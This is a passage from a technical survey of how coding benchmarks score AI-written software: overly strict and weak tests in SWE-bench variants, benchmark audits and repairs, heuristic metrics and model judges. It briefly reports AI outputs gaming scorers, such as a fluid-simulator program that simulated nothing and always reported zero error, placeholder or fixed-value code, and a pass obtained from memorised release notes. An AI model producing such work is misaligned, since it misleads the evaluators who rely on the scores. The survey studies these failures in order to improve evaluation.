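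*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives a subtler example, django-16667. A date-entry component in the web framework Django crashes when someone submits an extremely large year, month or day. The issue describes the crash but not what the component should return instead. The hidden test accepts only the string "0-0-0". A developer could reasonably return the submitted values, as the component already does for other invalid dates. This would stop the crash but fail the test.

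It is harder to show that a test is too strict than that it is too weak. If a wrong patch passes, anyone can expose the weak test by running the patch on an input where it misbehaves. But if a patch fails, either the patch or the test may be wrong. To find out which, someone has to judge the patch against a specification in ordinary language, which may not be clear or complete enough to decide.

A scoring error is therefore easy to mistake for a fault in the generated program. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports 28 defects in its own benchmark's scoring programs, and the researchers had first attributed all but one to the model. Twenty-four of the defects rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work. Researchers are more likely to investigate a surprising failure than a pass, so the true ratio may be lower than twelve to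 one.

### Detecting overspecified tests

Aggarwal and Hu used only the specification and the test code to look for overspecified tests. They scored each task from 1 to 4 on whether its tests would pass every correct fix that a competent developer could reasonably write from the specification.

| Score | What the tests check |
|---|---|
| 1 | The specified behaviour, almost exactly as described |
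| 2 | Also details that a careful reader would infer |
| 3 | One of several valid visible results, such as an exact message |
| 4 | How the fix was written, such as a private function or an unmentioned name |

Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, scored the tasks separately. The panel flagged a task only if both gave it a 3 or 4.

Aggarwal and Hu measured the panel's accuracy on 206 tasks that had not been used to develop the instructions. Earlier human audits had found overspecified tests in 112 of them. The other 94 had satisfied three human annotators, and at least 90% of the top 30 submissions had solved them with different patches. The panel flagged 89% of the overspecified tasks and 4% of the others. Claude alone had the same rates, so the second judge brought no measurable benefit on these tasks. GPT alone flagged 94% of the overspecified tasks but also 18% of the others.

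Ordinary tasks seem to be harder to judge than the validation tasks, which were clear cases. Cohen's kappa between the two models was 0.82 on the validation tasks but about 0.6 on the full benchmarks. In the full benchmarks, the panel flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). The figure for SWE-Bench Pro is less certain because Aggarwal and Hu had no Pro tasks known to be fine, so they could not measure how often the panel flagged such tasks by mistake.

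The top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of flagged tasks and 88% of unflagged ones. Strict tests could explain this gap, but so could a tendency to flag difficult tasks. To separate these explanations, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the suspect requirements, then reran 2,186 old patches that had failed at least one fail-to-pass test but broken nothing else. They counted a loosened suite only if it still failed the unfixed code, passed the reference patch and accepted the patches that had passed before. Under these rules, 61% of the failed patches now passed.

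More patches pass weaker tests whether or not the original tests were too strict, so the experiment needed a control. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the 417 patches that had failed now passed. Most of these patches came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the removed check had covered. Some of the 61% are probably wrong in the same way, and Aggarwal and Hu treat that figure as an upper bound. If every newly passing patch were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points.

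The difference between 61% and 29% is good evidence that the flags identify real problems, but it is not fully independent, because the model that loosened the tests was also one of the judges and was given both judges' explanations. Without those explanations, and with permission to leave tests alone, the model changed none of the 79 control tasks, and 49% of the patches that had failed on flagged tasks still passed the loosened tests.

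Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, used a more direct check on SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training agents. For each suspect assertion, coding agents wrote a "witness", a patch that follows the issue but differs from the reference patch in the suspect detail. A task counted as flawed if its tests rejected a witness that the models considered reasonable, which happened in 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%). This count still depends on the models' judgement of which witnesses are reasonable. Two of the researchers independently checked 45 suspect details without knowing the verdicts, and both agreed that the issue left 33 of them open.

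In a sample of the original collection, they also judged 74% of the tasks that a small model never solved to be flawed beyond repair, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A benchmark team that keeps only the tasks that models fail may therefore be selecting flawed tasks.

### Tests that are too weak

A test suite can accept a wrong program because it never runs the faulty code, or because it runs the code without checking the result closely enough. In seaborn-3010, for example, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data in two lists, `x` and `y`. The original test had missing values in both lists. One agent's patch passed that test but raised an error when only `x` had a missing value.

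Yu and colleagues looked for inadequate tests with UTBoost, which uses a model to write extra tests and then compares an agent's patch with the reference patch. If the two behave differently, two researchers examine the case. They found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Together with errors in reading the test logs, these had let 169 wrong patches pass. Correcting the results changed the rank of 11 of the 45 agents.

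*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) later searched much harder for wrong patches. A model first wrote tests for code that was connected to the reference patch but not run by existing tests. It then wrote mutants, which are versions of the reference patch altered to contain a plausible mistake but still pass the original tests, and added tests to catch them. The first step raised the number of tasks with a newly exposed wrong patch only from 190 to 198, while the mutants raised it to 251, which suggests that tests can run a line of code without adequately checking what it does.

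The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests for the top 30 agents. All 30 agents changed rank, and the leader fell from first place with 78.8% to fifth with 62.2%. The overall order was still similar, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between the old and new leaderboards, where 1 would mean no change. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches, so the number of wrong patches found depends heavily on how thorough the tests are.

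Stronger tests can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected their SWE-ABS tests and found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the reference patch. They corrected these tests before calculating the main results. Excluding the new tests for those 53 tasks instead lowers the share of rejected patches to about 15%, and 25 agents change rank rather than 30.

The leading example in SWE-ABS also shows how hard it is to tell whether an added test is a needed correction or overspecified, since that depends on what the specification implies. In django-10973, developers had to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The reference patch converts the password to text, but 25 accepted patches did not, so they fail if the password is a number. SWE-ABS counts this as a fault, but a reader could argue that numeric passwords are outside the issue,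 which concerns how to pass the password.

In the SWE-Gym audit, Zhang and colleagues used a narrower definition that avoids much of this argument. They counted a passing patch as wrong only if two models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it changed behaviour that the original code and the reference patch shared. By this rule, 26% of 1,854 passing patches were wrong and another 37% were undetermined. The rule catches patches that break existing behaviour but misses incomplete fixes.

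A test is particularly weak if it relies on what the program reports about itself. In one task by Liu and colleagues, agents had to build a fluid simulator, and the scoring program read a measure of numerical error from the simulator's own output. A 134-line program that contained no simulation copied formulas from the specification and always reported an error of zero. This program passed after the researchers renamed one output field.

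On SWE-bench Verified, strengthening weak tests lowered scores by an average of 14.6 points, while loosening overly strict tests would raise them by roughly 7 to 12. These changes affect different patches, so an agent's score may look about right although the verdicts on individual patches are wrong. Even perfect tests would check only behaviour, so a maintainer may still reject a patch that passes them.

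### How well people screen tests

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench by hand. OpenAI recruited 93 developers who knew Python and had passed a trial round. Three of them separately reviewed each of 1,699 tasks. They scored each task from 0 to 3, where 3 was the most severe, on how poorly the issue described the problem and on whether the tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either question.

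This rule removes some good tasks to catch more bad ones. Reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for potentially unfair tests and 38.3% for unclear descriptions. In all, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks and drew the final 500 from the rest. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as one would expect if many removed tasks had been impossible.

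Many flawed tasks still remained. The research organisation Epoch AI was confident that only 5% to 10% of the remaining tasks were flawed, partly because three people had checked each one. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. At least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks were therefore seriously flawed.

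Reviewers who see only the reference patch can easily miss an overspecified test, because they have to imagine the other correct patches it might reject. They also have to imagine the wrong patches that a weak test would accept. Later auditors could examine thousands of real attempts instead.

The same audit found that an agent may pass an unfair test because the answer was in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to complete from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a new parameter named `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from Django's release notes. Overspecified tests can therefore favour models trained on the relevant project.

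OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks include written requirements and descriptions of new interfaces, and later audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents examined these tasks, ran their tests and studied failed attempts. A researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the public tasks) to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and together identified 249 (34.1%) as broken.

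The engineers and the agent-assisted review agreed on the type of fault in 74% of cases. They differed most on weak tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agent-assisted review in 4.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so these percentages exclude any faults the filter missed.

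Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model with that score must have gained at least 10 percentage points from broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. Weak tests, lucky guesses and remembered solutions could all have contributed.

Aggarwal and Hu's panel flagged 35% of the same benchmark for overspecified tests alone, more than OpenAI's estimate for all faults combined. OpenAI's agents and engineers could consult the reference patch, and the agents could also search the project's code for conventions that settle details that seem unspecified. Aggarwal and Hu deliberately withheld both the patch and the code from their judges, and they acknowledge that the missing context can cause false flags.

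### Repairing a benchmark

SWE-Bench Pro V2 is the most extensive repair so far of the benchmarks discussed here. Dan and colleagues used models to audit it for faults, 23 engineers checked the claims from the last round of audits, and a final review covered the whole set. The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642.

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction omits | 119 | 22 |
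| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instruction gives away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Fault in the scoring program or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

These 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, but the original tests did not necessarily score solutions wrongly on all of them. More than half of the changes were to the scoring program or environment, and many of those only stopped the program from running unrelated tests that could crash or time out.

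When a test required something that the instruction did not mention, Dan and colleagues added it to the instruction and left the test unchanged. In one task, agents had named an application "Sample.app", as the instruction implied, but the test required "Sample". The revised instruction requires agents to remove the suffix. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, then wrote a solution from the revised text. The repair went ahead only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

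The main danger of loosening a test is that wrong patches may start to pass, and adding the missing requirement to the task description avoids this. However, it makes the task more prescriptive, and it cannot fix a test that depends on how the reference patch happens to work, because stating the requirement would give away the solution. Zhang and colleagues ran into this limit in SWE-Gym, where only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed their checks. On the repaired tasks, the small model succeeded in an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts, and in one task a single added sentence raised the number of successes from zero to seven. Its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same.

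The eleven systems that Dan and colleagues tested on the repaired benchmark solved between 87.2% and 99.4% of its tasks. Scores this high are strong evidence that correct patches can now pass. Weak tests also produce high scores, however, so these results are not evidence that wrong patches fail. Dan and colleagues discarded 33 tasks with inadequate tests and added an assertion to one other task, but otherwise wrote no new tests to catch wrong patches.

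### Checking a suite before trusting it

A team can find many of these faults before it publishes a score by using the following checks, which combine methods from the studies above. The team should repeat the checks after every repair, because loosening a test can make it too weak and strengthening it can make it too strict.

1. Run the suite on a known correct program and on an empty or unfixed one. The correct program must pass and the other must fail. Zhang and colleagues, who had to certify existing tests before using them to evaluate *Veritas*, also required three repeated runs to agree.
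2. Match every assertion to a sentence in the specification or to an established convention. If there is no match, add the requirement or loosen the assertion.
3. Ask someone who has seen neither the tests nor the reference program to write a solution from the specification alone. If the suite rejects it, find out whether the solution or the test is wrong.
4. Write several plausible but wrong programs, including one that handles only the example in the specification. Then delete individual checks from the suite. If no verdict changes after a deletion, either the check adds nothing or the sample programs are too similar to reveal its value.
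5. Confirm that the method described in the specification can reach any numerical pass mark, and calculate the result from the program's output instead of accepting a figure that the program reports about itself.
6. Read a sample of real failures and real passes. Start with cases where several independently written programs give the same "wrong" answer, because the expected answer may be the mistake.
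7. Score each program in a clean environment, with no access to the original solution, and check that the recorded result matches the test log.

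## Scoring with heuristics

Writing good tests takes skilled work, and programs with elaborate interfaces or unpredictable behaviour are especially hard to test. In *ChatDev*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023) considered it impractical to write test cases for many of the 1,200 program descriptions in their Software Requirement Description Dataset (SRDD), which covers areas such as games, work and education. They used heuristic scores instead, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 still rely on the same scores. However, a program can score well on every heuristic without meeting its requirements.

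### Placeholder code

Models sometimes leave part of a program unwritten and mark the gap with a placeholder, such as a "TODO" comment or Python's `pass`, a statement that does nothing. Qian and colleagues define completeness as the share of programs without any placeholders. *Co-Saving* (Qiu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses the share of source files without any. A program with a placeholder in one of its ten files is incomplete under the first definition but 90% complete under the second.

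This check finds only the gaps that the model has marked. The export button in the earlier habit tracker example does nothing, but the program counts as complete if the button's function simply ends with `return`. Qian and colleagues warn of a similar fault in information management systems, where agents may return fixed values instead of looking them up in a database.

The check can also reject finished programs, because `pass` has legitimate uses, such as ignoring a harmless error, and a to-do list app may well have "TODO" in its title.

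### Starting without a crash

Executability is the share of programs that compile and run. Zeng and colleagues call the usual check "coarse-grained", since an app that opens an empty window passes it. Unfinished code can score higher because it has fewer parts that could crash. Qiu and colleagues observed that simpler systems often define the parts of a complex program without implementing them, which inflates their executability.

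A program can also run without errors and without meeting its main requirement. *CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) asked models for Java programs that run several threads, or sequences of instructions, at the same time. Single-threaded programs could still compile and run without errors, so the researchers added a check that counts the threads.

A crash at startup is more informative, because a program that never starts is useless to its user. But the computer that runs the check may have caused the crash. When ChatDev's agents tested their programs, 45.76% of the errors were "module not found" errors, meaning Python could not find code the program tried to import. This can happen because the model invented a library or because a real one was not installed.

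### Similarity between specification and code

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the content of a text, so that texts about similar things have similar lists. If $a$ is the embedding of the specification and $b$ is the embedding of the code, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Qian and colleagues call it "consistency", but it doesn't measure whether a scorer gives the same verdict each time. They remove comments from the code before scoring it, because a comment could copy the specification.

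A habit tracker with functions named `add_habit` and `reset_streak` will resemble its specification whether or not those functions work. The similarity score may therefore barely change, or even rise, when programs get much worse. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (Yin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) ran seven frameworks on SRDD and scored them with ChatDev's script. One framework, SE-Agent, worked in three rounds. Between the first and the third, the share of programs that ran fell from 90% to 26%, while average similarity rose from 0.71 to 0.79.

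Similarity also fails to reflect large improvements. In 2023, ChatDev used GPT-3.5, and 56% of its programs had no placeholders. *ChatDev 2.0* (Yao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) ran the original framework with GPT-4o and raised this share to 96.7%, but similarity fell from 0.802 to 0.792.

Changing the embedding model can have a much larger effect. *UA-ChatDev* (Ogunsusi, Qian and Dong, 2026) adds a component to ChatDev that looks up information when an agent seems unsure. The paper reports a similarity of 0.927 and presents it as an improvement on ChatDev's published 0.802. However, it uses CodeBERT embeddings, while ChatDev's script uses OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. The system already scored 0.926 without the new component, so the component explains almost none of the difference.

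A simple control would be to compare each program with the specification of a different task. If the similarity stayed near 0.8, most of the score would not depend on the requirements.

### Overlap with a reference solution

When a reference solution exists, researchers can compare the generated code with it directly. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many short sequences of words or symbols the two texts share. CodeBLEU adapts this to programs. As *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) explains, it is a weighted sum of four parts:

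- ordinary BLEU
- a version of BLEU that gives programming keywords more weight
- the match between the programs' grammatical structures
- the match between their data flows, meaning which values depend on which others

Suppose the reference solution for the habit tracker contains `if missed_day: streak = 0`, and a model writes `if not missed_day: streak = 0`. The extra word makes the app reset the streak on the wrong days, but the code's overlap with the reference remains very high. A correct program with different names and structure could score far lower. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), a survey, cites earlier evidence that programs with different behaviour often have higher BLEU scores than equivalent ones.

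*MATCH* (2025) measured how closely these scores follow correctness in short pieces of code. On MBPP-Eval, which has around 100 tests per task, BLEU had a correlation of only 0.128 with the share of tests passed, and CodeBLEU 0.189. On another dataset, their correlations with experienced developers' grades were higher, at 0.286 and 0.424 respectively.

Training can make similarity scores much better. *MATCH* introduces a metric that compares the task description with the code and learns from examples whose correctness is already known. It reached a correlation of 0.574 on MBPP-Eval without a reference solution. But its 15,679 training examples for that benchmark were already scored with tests, and the results cover short functions rather than whole applications.

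### ChatDev's composite score

Qian and colleagues multiply completeness, executability and similarity to get a score they call quality. They used it to compare ChatDev with MetaGPT and the single-agent system GPT-Engineer, all using GPT-3.5. ChatDev is a multi-agent framework in which agents with roles such as programmer and tester collaborate through conversation.

| Framework | Completeness | Executability | Similarity | Composite |
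|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Engineer | 0.5022 | 0.3583 | 0.7887 | 0.142 |
| MetaGPT | 0.4834 | 0.4145 | 0.7601 | 0.152 |
| ChatDev | 0.5600 | 0.8800 | 0.8021 | 0.395 |

For ChatDev and MetaGPT, the calculations are

$$0.5600 \times 0.8800 \times 0.8021 \approx 0.395$$

$$0.4834 \times 0.4145 \times 0.7601 \approx 0.152$$

ChatDev's composite score is about 2.6 times MetaGPT's, mainly because its programs started far more often. Its executability is 2.12 times as high, while its completeness is 1.16 times as high and its similarity 1.06 times. Without similarity, the composites would be 0.493 for ChatDev and 0.200 for MetaGPT, a ratio of almost 2.5.

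Multiplying the averages also hides how many programs pass both of the first two checks. Since 56% of ChatDev's programs had no placeholders and 88% ran, the share that passed both could be between 44% and 56%. For MetaGPT, it could be between zero and 41%.

A one-line program that prints its own specification would score well on all three parts because it has no placeholders, it runs, and its text closely resembles the specification. Removing comments would not prevent this, since the copied text is part of the code.

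Qian and colleagues also had people and GPT-4 compare the programs in pairs. People preferred ChatDev's program to MetaGPT's in 88.00% of cases and MetaGPT's in 7.92%, and the rest were draws. GPT-4 also chose ChatDev's more often, but by a smaller margin, 57.08% to 37.50%. Against GPT-Engineer, ChatDev won 90.16% of the human comparisons and 77.08% of GPT-4's.

The human preferences support the composite's ranking, with ChatDev far ahead of two similar competitors. But startup failures alone could explain much of the preference for ChatDev. If ChatDev's and MetaGPT's failures were independent, only ChatDev's program would start in about 52% of their pairs, and only MetaGPT's in about 5%. In those pairs, a person would easily choose the program that started, even if it met few of the requirements.

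Researchers still use the composite as a main measure of software quality. In the comparison by Yin and colleagues, OpenHands came first with 0.47 because virtually all its programs ran, although only 60% were free of placeholders. Ogunsusi and colleagues and the *ChatDev 2.0* study also multiply the three parts. *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity* (2026) averages them instead, which would raise ChatDev's 2023 score from 0.395 to 0.747. Readers therefore cannot compare "quality" figures across papers without checking the formula. *Mind Your Own Role* (2026) shows that SRDD is also still used to evaluate complete programs.

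### Code size

Researchers sometimes treat longer programs as more complete. Qian and colleagues report that ChatDev wrote an average of 144 lines per program and GPT-Engineer 70, and suggest that a larger codebase may offer more functionality. A program of a few lines is indeed unlikely to be a full application, but copying every function under a second name would double the line count without adding any features. A concise, well-designed program would also score lower than a longer one with the same features.

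In *Co-Saving*, Qiu and colleagues multiply the composite by a fourth score, based on lines of code, to correct for short, unfinished programs that run easily. This changes which system ranks first. Multiplying only the original three scores gives about 0.77 for ReAct, a single-agent method, and 0.45 for Co-Saving, which would put Co-Saving fifth out of eight systems. With code size included, Co-Saving comes first with 0.25 and ReAct falls to 0.20. MetaGPT has the highest size score, although only 11% of its programs ran.

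### A comparison with human evaluation

*Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Collaboration Networks for Software Development* (Hu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatDev's scores against human judgement. Its benchmark, rSDE-Bench, has 53 tasks (45 websites and eight games) and a separate test for each of its 616 requirements. Two engineers used the generated software and checked by hand which requirements it met, which took each of them about four hours.

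| Automated score | Correlation with human evaluation |
|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.2583 |
| ChatDev's composite | 0.3041 |
| Share of tests passed | 0.9922 |

In one of their examples, a program met only two of 13 requirements but had an indirect score of 0.89.

The correlations are based on at most 16 group averages. Hu and colleagues do not state the number, but they compared four systems (GPT-4o-Mini alone, MetaGPT, ChatDev and their own EvoMAC) on basic and advanced requirements for websites and games. Even if all 16 averages were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the composite's correlation would run from about -0.23 to 0.70. The interval for the tests would be about 0.98 to 1.00. The tests therefore clearly followed the human averages more closely, but the exact figures for the heuristics are too uncertain to be informative.

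As with the scores on SWE-bench Verified, false acceptances and false rejections can also cancel out, which leaves a correlation over group averages near 1. Suppose experts and tests each judge 100 requirements for three systems:

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements met, according to experts | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Requirements met, according to tests | 20 | 50 | 80 |
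| Wrongly accepted by tests | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrongly rejected by tests | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The averages match perfectly, so the correlation is 1, but the tests give the wrong result for 20 of every 100 requirements. For System A, half of the requirements that pass the tests are not met. These tests would rank the three systems correctly but would not reliably show which features of System A work.

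Large differences between the groups also make a high correlation easier to reach. In rSDE-Bench, MetaGPT passed none of the advanced tests, while EvoMAC passed about 89% of the basic website tests. Errors of a few percentage points hardly affect a correlation across such a wide range, but they could easily reverse the order of two similar systems.

The specifications also suited automated testing. The one for the puzzle game Sokoban, for example, gives exact starting positions and requires the program to log every move in a file with fixed field names. SRDD's short descriptions omit such details, so tests written for them could reject many correct programs. The study is good evidence against using similarity or the composite to measure whether programs meet requirements, but it doesn't show that tests would work equally well on SRDD.

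### Heuristics as a first filter

Heuristics are most useful before the main evaluation. Huang and colleagues first compile each program, then send only those that compile to a slower tool that explores the orders in which the threads can run. Experts can also save time by setting aside programs that do not start, once someone has checked that the cause is not a library missing from the computer. A search for placeholders can direct them to unfinished functions, and an unusually low line count can reveal an almost empty project. Similarity and overlap scores are much less suitable, since a low score may only mean that the developer chose different names or a different design.

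Programs that fail the filter should still count as failures in the final score. In the 2023 comparison, dropping programs that did not run would have removed 59% of MetaGPT's programs and 12% of ChatDev's. The averages would then have compared most of ChatDev's programs with only the 41% of MetaGPT's that ran.

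## Scoring with model judges and browser agents

Model judges can assess requirements that heuristics cannot check and that have no tests. Their accuracy depends heavily on the evidence they receive, which may be the source code, selected files or the running application.

### Reading the code and ruling on each requirement

The simplest design puts the material into a prompt and asks for verdicts. Zeng and colleagues use it in E2EDevBench, after their test-migration agent has adapted the original project's tests to the new program:

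1. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the requirements document, the generated code and the results of the migrated tests.
2. It marks each requirement as implemented or not implemented. The researchers ask for a yes-or-no verdict because earlier studies found such verdicts more reliable than subjective scores.
3. The researchers repeat the request until they have three independent sets of verdicts.
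4. A requirement counts as implemented only if all three runs marked it so.

Such a judge could detect from the code of the habit tracker in the first section that nothing resets the streak after a missed day. But it has to infer the program's behavior from the text, and one faulty line is easy to miss among thousands. Test results help, although a badly migrated test could mislead the judge.

Requiring all three runs to agree makes the score stricter, because a requirement on which they disagree stays in the total but earns no credit. This can affect some systems more than others. All the systems worked on the same 50 projects. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a single agent received unanimous verdicts, for or against, on an average of 50.5 requirements per project, while a team of designer, developer and tester agents received them on only 44.7. The runs therefore disagreed on at least 5.8 of the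 team's requirements per project, more than a tenth of the total.

### Finding and opening the relevant files

A judge with tools collects its own evidence for each requirement. Zhuge and colleagues built one for DevAI and called the approach Agent-as-a-Judge. Their best version has five modules:

1. The *graph* module maps the project's files and how they depend on each other.
2. The *locate* module gives a model the requirement and the folder structure, and the model names up to five relevant files.
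3. The *read* module opens those files, which may be code, images, videos or documents.
4. The *retrieve* module searches the trajectory, a log of everything the developer agent did. It extracts the latest steps in which the agent ran, loaded or saved the relevant files, along with any error messages.
5. The *ask* module gives a model the requirement and the collected evidence. The model answers "satisfied" or "unsatisfied" and gives a short reason.

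One DevAI task, for example, requires a chart of a speech recogniser's errors at `results/figures/confusion_matrix.png`. The judge can find the file, look at the image, and check in the trajectory whether the script that made it ran properly. Without a trajectory, the judge can inspect only the finished files.

None of these modules runs the program. The judge has access to the results of earlier runs, but it cannot test an input that the developer agent never tried.

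### Operating the application

A browser agent judges a web application by using it. Tran and colleagues score every app in Vibe Code Bench this way:

1. Before any model builds an app, people and models prepare 6 to 23 workflows for it. A workflow is a written sequence of steps. One for a social network tells the agent to sign up, publish a post, edit it, delete it, and check that it has gone from both the feed and the profile page.
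2. The evaluation program starts the finished app in an isolated environment. If the app does not start, all its workflows fail.
3. For each workflow, the agent opens a new browser session, looks at the page, and clicks and types as a user would. It can take up to 100 actions.
4. The agent marks each written step as passed or failed.
5. A workflow passes if at least 90% of its steps pass, and the app's score is the share of workflows that pass.

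The agent does not need to know function names or button locations. It could recognise "Please enter a name" in the habit tracker as an error message, although the hidden test rejected that wording. It would also find that the export button does nothing. But like the human reviewers, it judges only what the written steps cover.

Under the 90% threshold, a workflow with fewer than ten steps fails if a single step fails or if the agent wrongly marks a single step as failed.

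### How well the DevAI judges matched the panel

Zhuge and colleagues introduced the judge with tools in the 2024 DevAI study and compared it with a plain model judge, which had no modules for selecting evidence. They ran both judges with and without trajectories, and call the version without them "black-box". The table shows the share of verdicts that matched the consensus of the three human raters. Brackets show Cohen's kappas, calculated from the published agreement and the shares of requirements that the judge and the panel marked as met.

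| Judge | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge, black-box | 84.15% (0.52) | 65.30% (0.25) | 60.38% (0.11) |
| Plain judge, with trajectories | 68.86% (0.18) | 71.85% (0.42) | 70.76% (0.40) |
| Judge with tools, black-box | 88.52% (0.68) | 83.88% (0.68) | 90.44% (0.80) |
| Judge with tools, with trajectories | 92.07% (0.77) | 86.61% (0.73) | 90.16% (0.80) |
| Always "not met" | 77.87% (0) | 55.20% (0) | 57.11% (0) |
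| Average single human rater | 89.34% | 84.88% | 85.70% |

When given trajectories, the judge with tools matched the consensus more often than the average rater did on all three frameworks, even though the raters had the advantage of having helped to form that consensus. A majority vote of the three raters matched it 94% to 95% of the time, more often than the judge did.

A judge that always answers "not met" provides a baseline for the other percentages. It scored 77.87% on MetaGPT because MetaGPT met so few requirements. The plain black-box judge scored 84.15%, only about six points higher. When given trajectories, the plain judge scored below the baseline on MetaGPT.

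On OpenHands, the plain black-box judge was barely better than chance. The published figures imply that it rejected about 83% of the requirements that the panel considered met, compared with about 11% for the judge with tools.

These false rejections also changed the ranking of the frameworks. The next table shows the share of requirements that each judge marked as met.

| Judge | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
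|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 22.13% | 44.80% | 42.89% |
| Plain judge, black-box | 19.39% | 12.56% | 11.47% |
| Plain judge, with trajectories | 28.68% | 38.79% | 43.16% |
| Judge with tools, black-box | 25.40% | 53.00% | 42.62% |
| Judge with tools, with trajectories | 23.49% | 46.44% | 43.44% |

The plain black-box judge ranked MetaGPT first, while the panel ranked it last by more than 20 points. The judge scored MetaGPT slightly too low and the other two frameworks far too low. MetaGPT saved much less code than the others, so the judge may have scored its short programs more accurately. The reversal occurred only when each requirement counted separately. When a requirement counted only if its prerequisites were also met, the judge ranked MetaGPT last, though it gave none of the frameworks more than about 4%.

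The judge with tools ranked the frameworks correctly, but without trajectories it exaggerated the difference between the top two. It put GPT-Pilot 10.4 points ahead of OpenHands, where the panel had found a gap of 1.9. With trajectories, the gap shrank to 3.0 points, possibly because GPT-Pilot often wrote code that used dummy data, which can look complete in the files but not in a log of the run. However, Zhuge and colleagues had to add their own code to the frameworks to record trajectories, and they describe such data as nearly inaccessible in practice.

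A judge's errors can cancel out in the overall score, as test errors can. When given trajectories, the plain judge scored OpenHands within 0.3 points of the panel's score, but 29% of its individual verdicts differed from the panel's.

### Which tools made the difference

Zhuge and colleagues ran an ablation, adding the modules one at a time and measuring agreement with the panel on OpenHands.

| Modules in use | Agreement |
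|---|---|
| Ask | 65.03% |
| Ask, graph | 75.95% |
| Ask, graph, read | 82.24% |
| Ask, graph, read, locate | 90.44% |
| Ask, graph, read, locate, retrieve | 90.16% |

Most of the improvement came from finding and opening the right files. The retrieve module made no difference on OpenHands but raised agreement on GPT-Pilot from 83.88% to 86.61%. Cutting the beginning of a long trajectory did not lower agreement, but cutting the end lowered it to 82.51% on GPT-Pilot, because the last steps describe the final state of the program.

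Three other modules made the judge worse. A search module that looked up similar code lowered agreement from 90.44% to 86.06%, perhaps because the projects were small enough for the judge to read without it. A planning module, which let the judge choose its next action, produced unstable evidence. A memory module gave the judge its earlier verdicts, and the researchers suspect that one favourable verdict made the next more likely. This is a reason to have the judge assess each requirement independently, as one would with human raters.

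Each module's measured contribution depends on the order in which the modules were added, since locating a file is of little use to a judge that cannot open it. Zhuge and colleagues also chose the modules by their effect on the same OpenHands verdicts that produced the 90%, so that figure may be slightly too high. The result for MetaGPT is reassuring because MetaGPT played no part in the published ablations.

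### Agreement in newer benchmarks

The judge that Zeng and colleagues used in E2EDevBench agreed with each of the three graduate students on 76% to 84% of the 546 requirements, nearly as often as the students agreed with each other (78% to 88%). Both ranges still leave room for many errors. If about half the requirements were met, the judge's agreement with the students would correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.52 to 0.68.

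*ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model judge a smaller role. The benchmark has 20 programming projects, mostly in C++. Hidden tests determine 80% of the score, and the other 20% comes from a code review for problems that tests cannot easily detect. Scripts check for violations that are simple to define, such as using a forbidden library. A model judges the rest, including whether a bookstore program improperly keeps its main data in memory instead of on disk.

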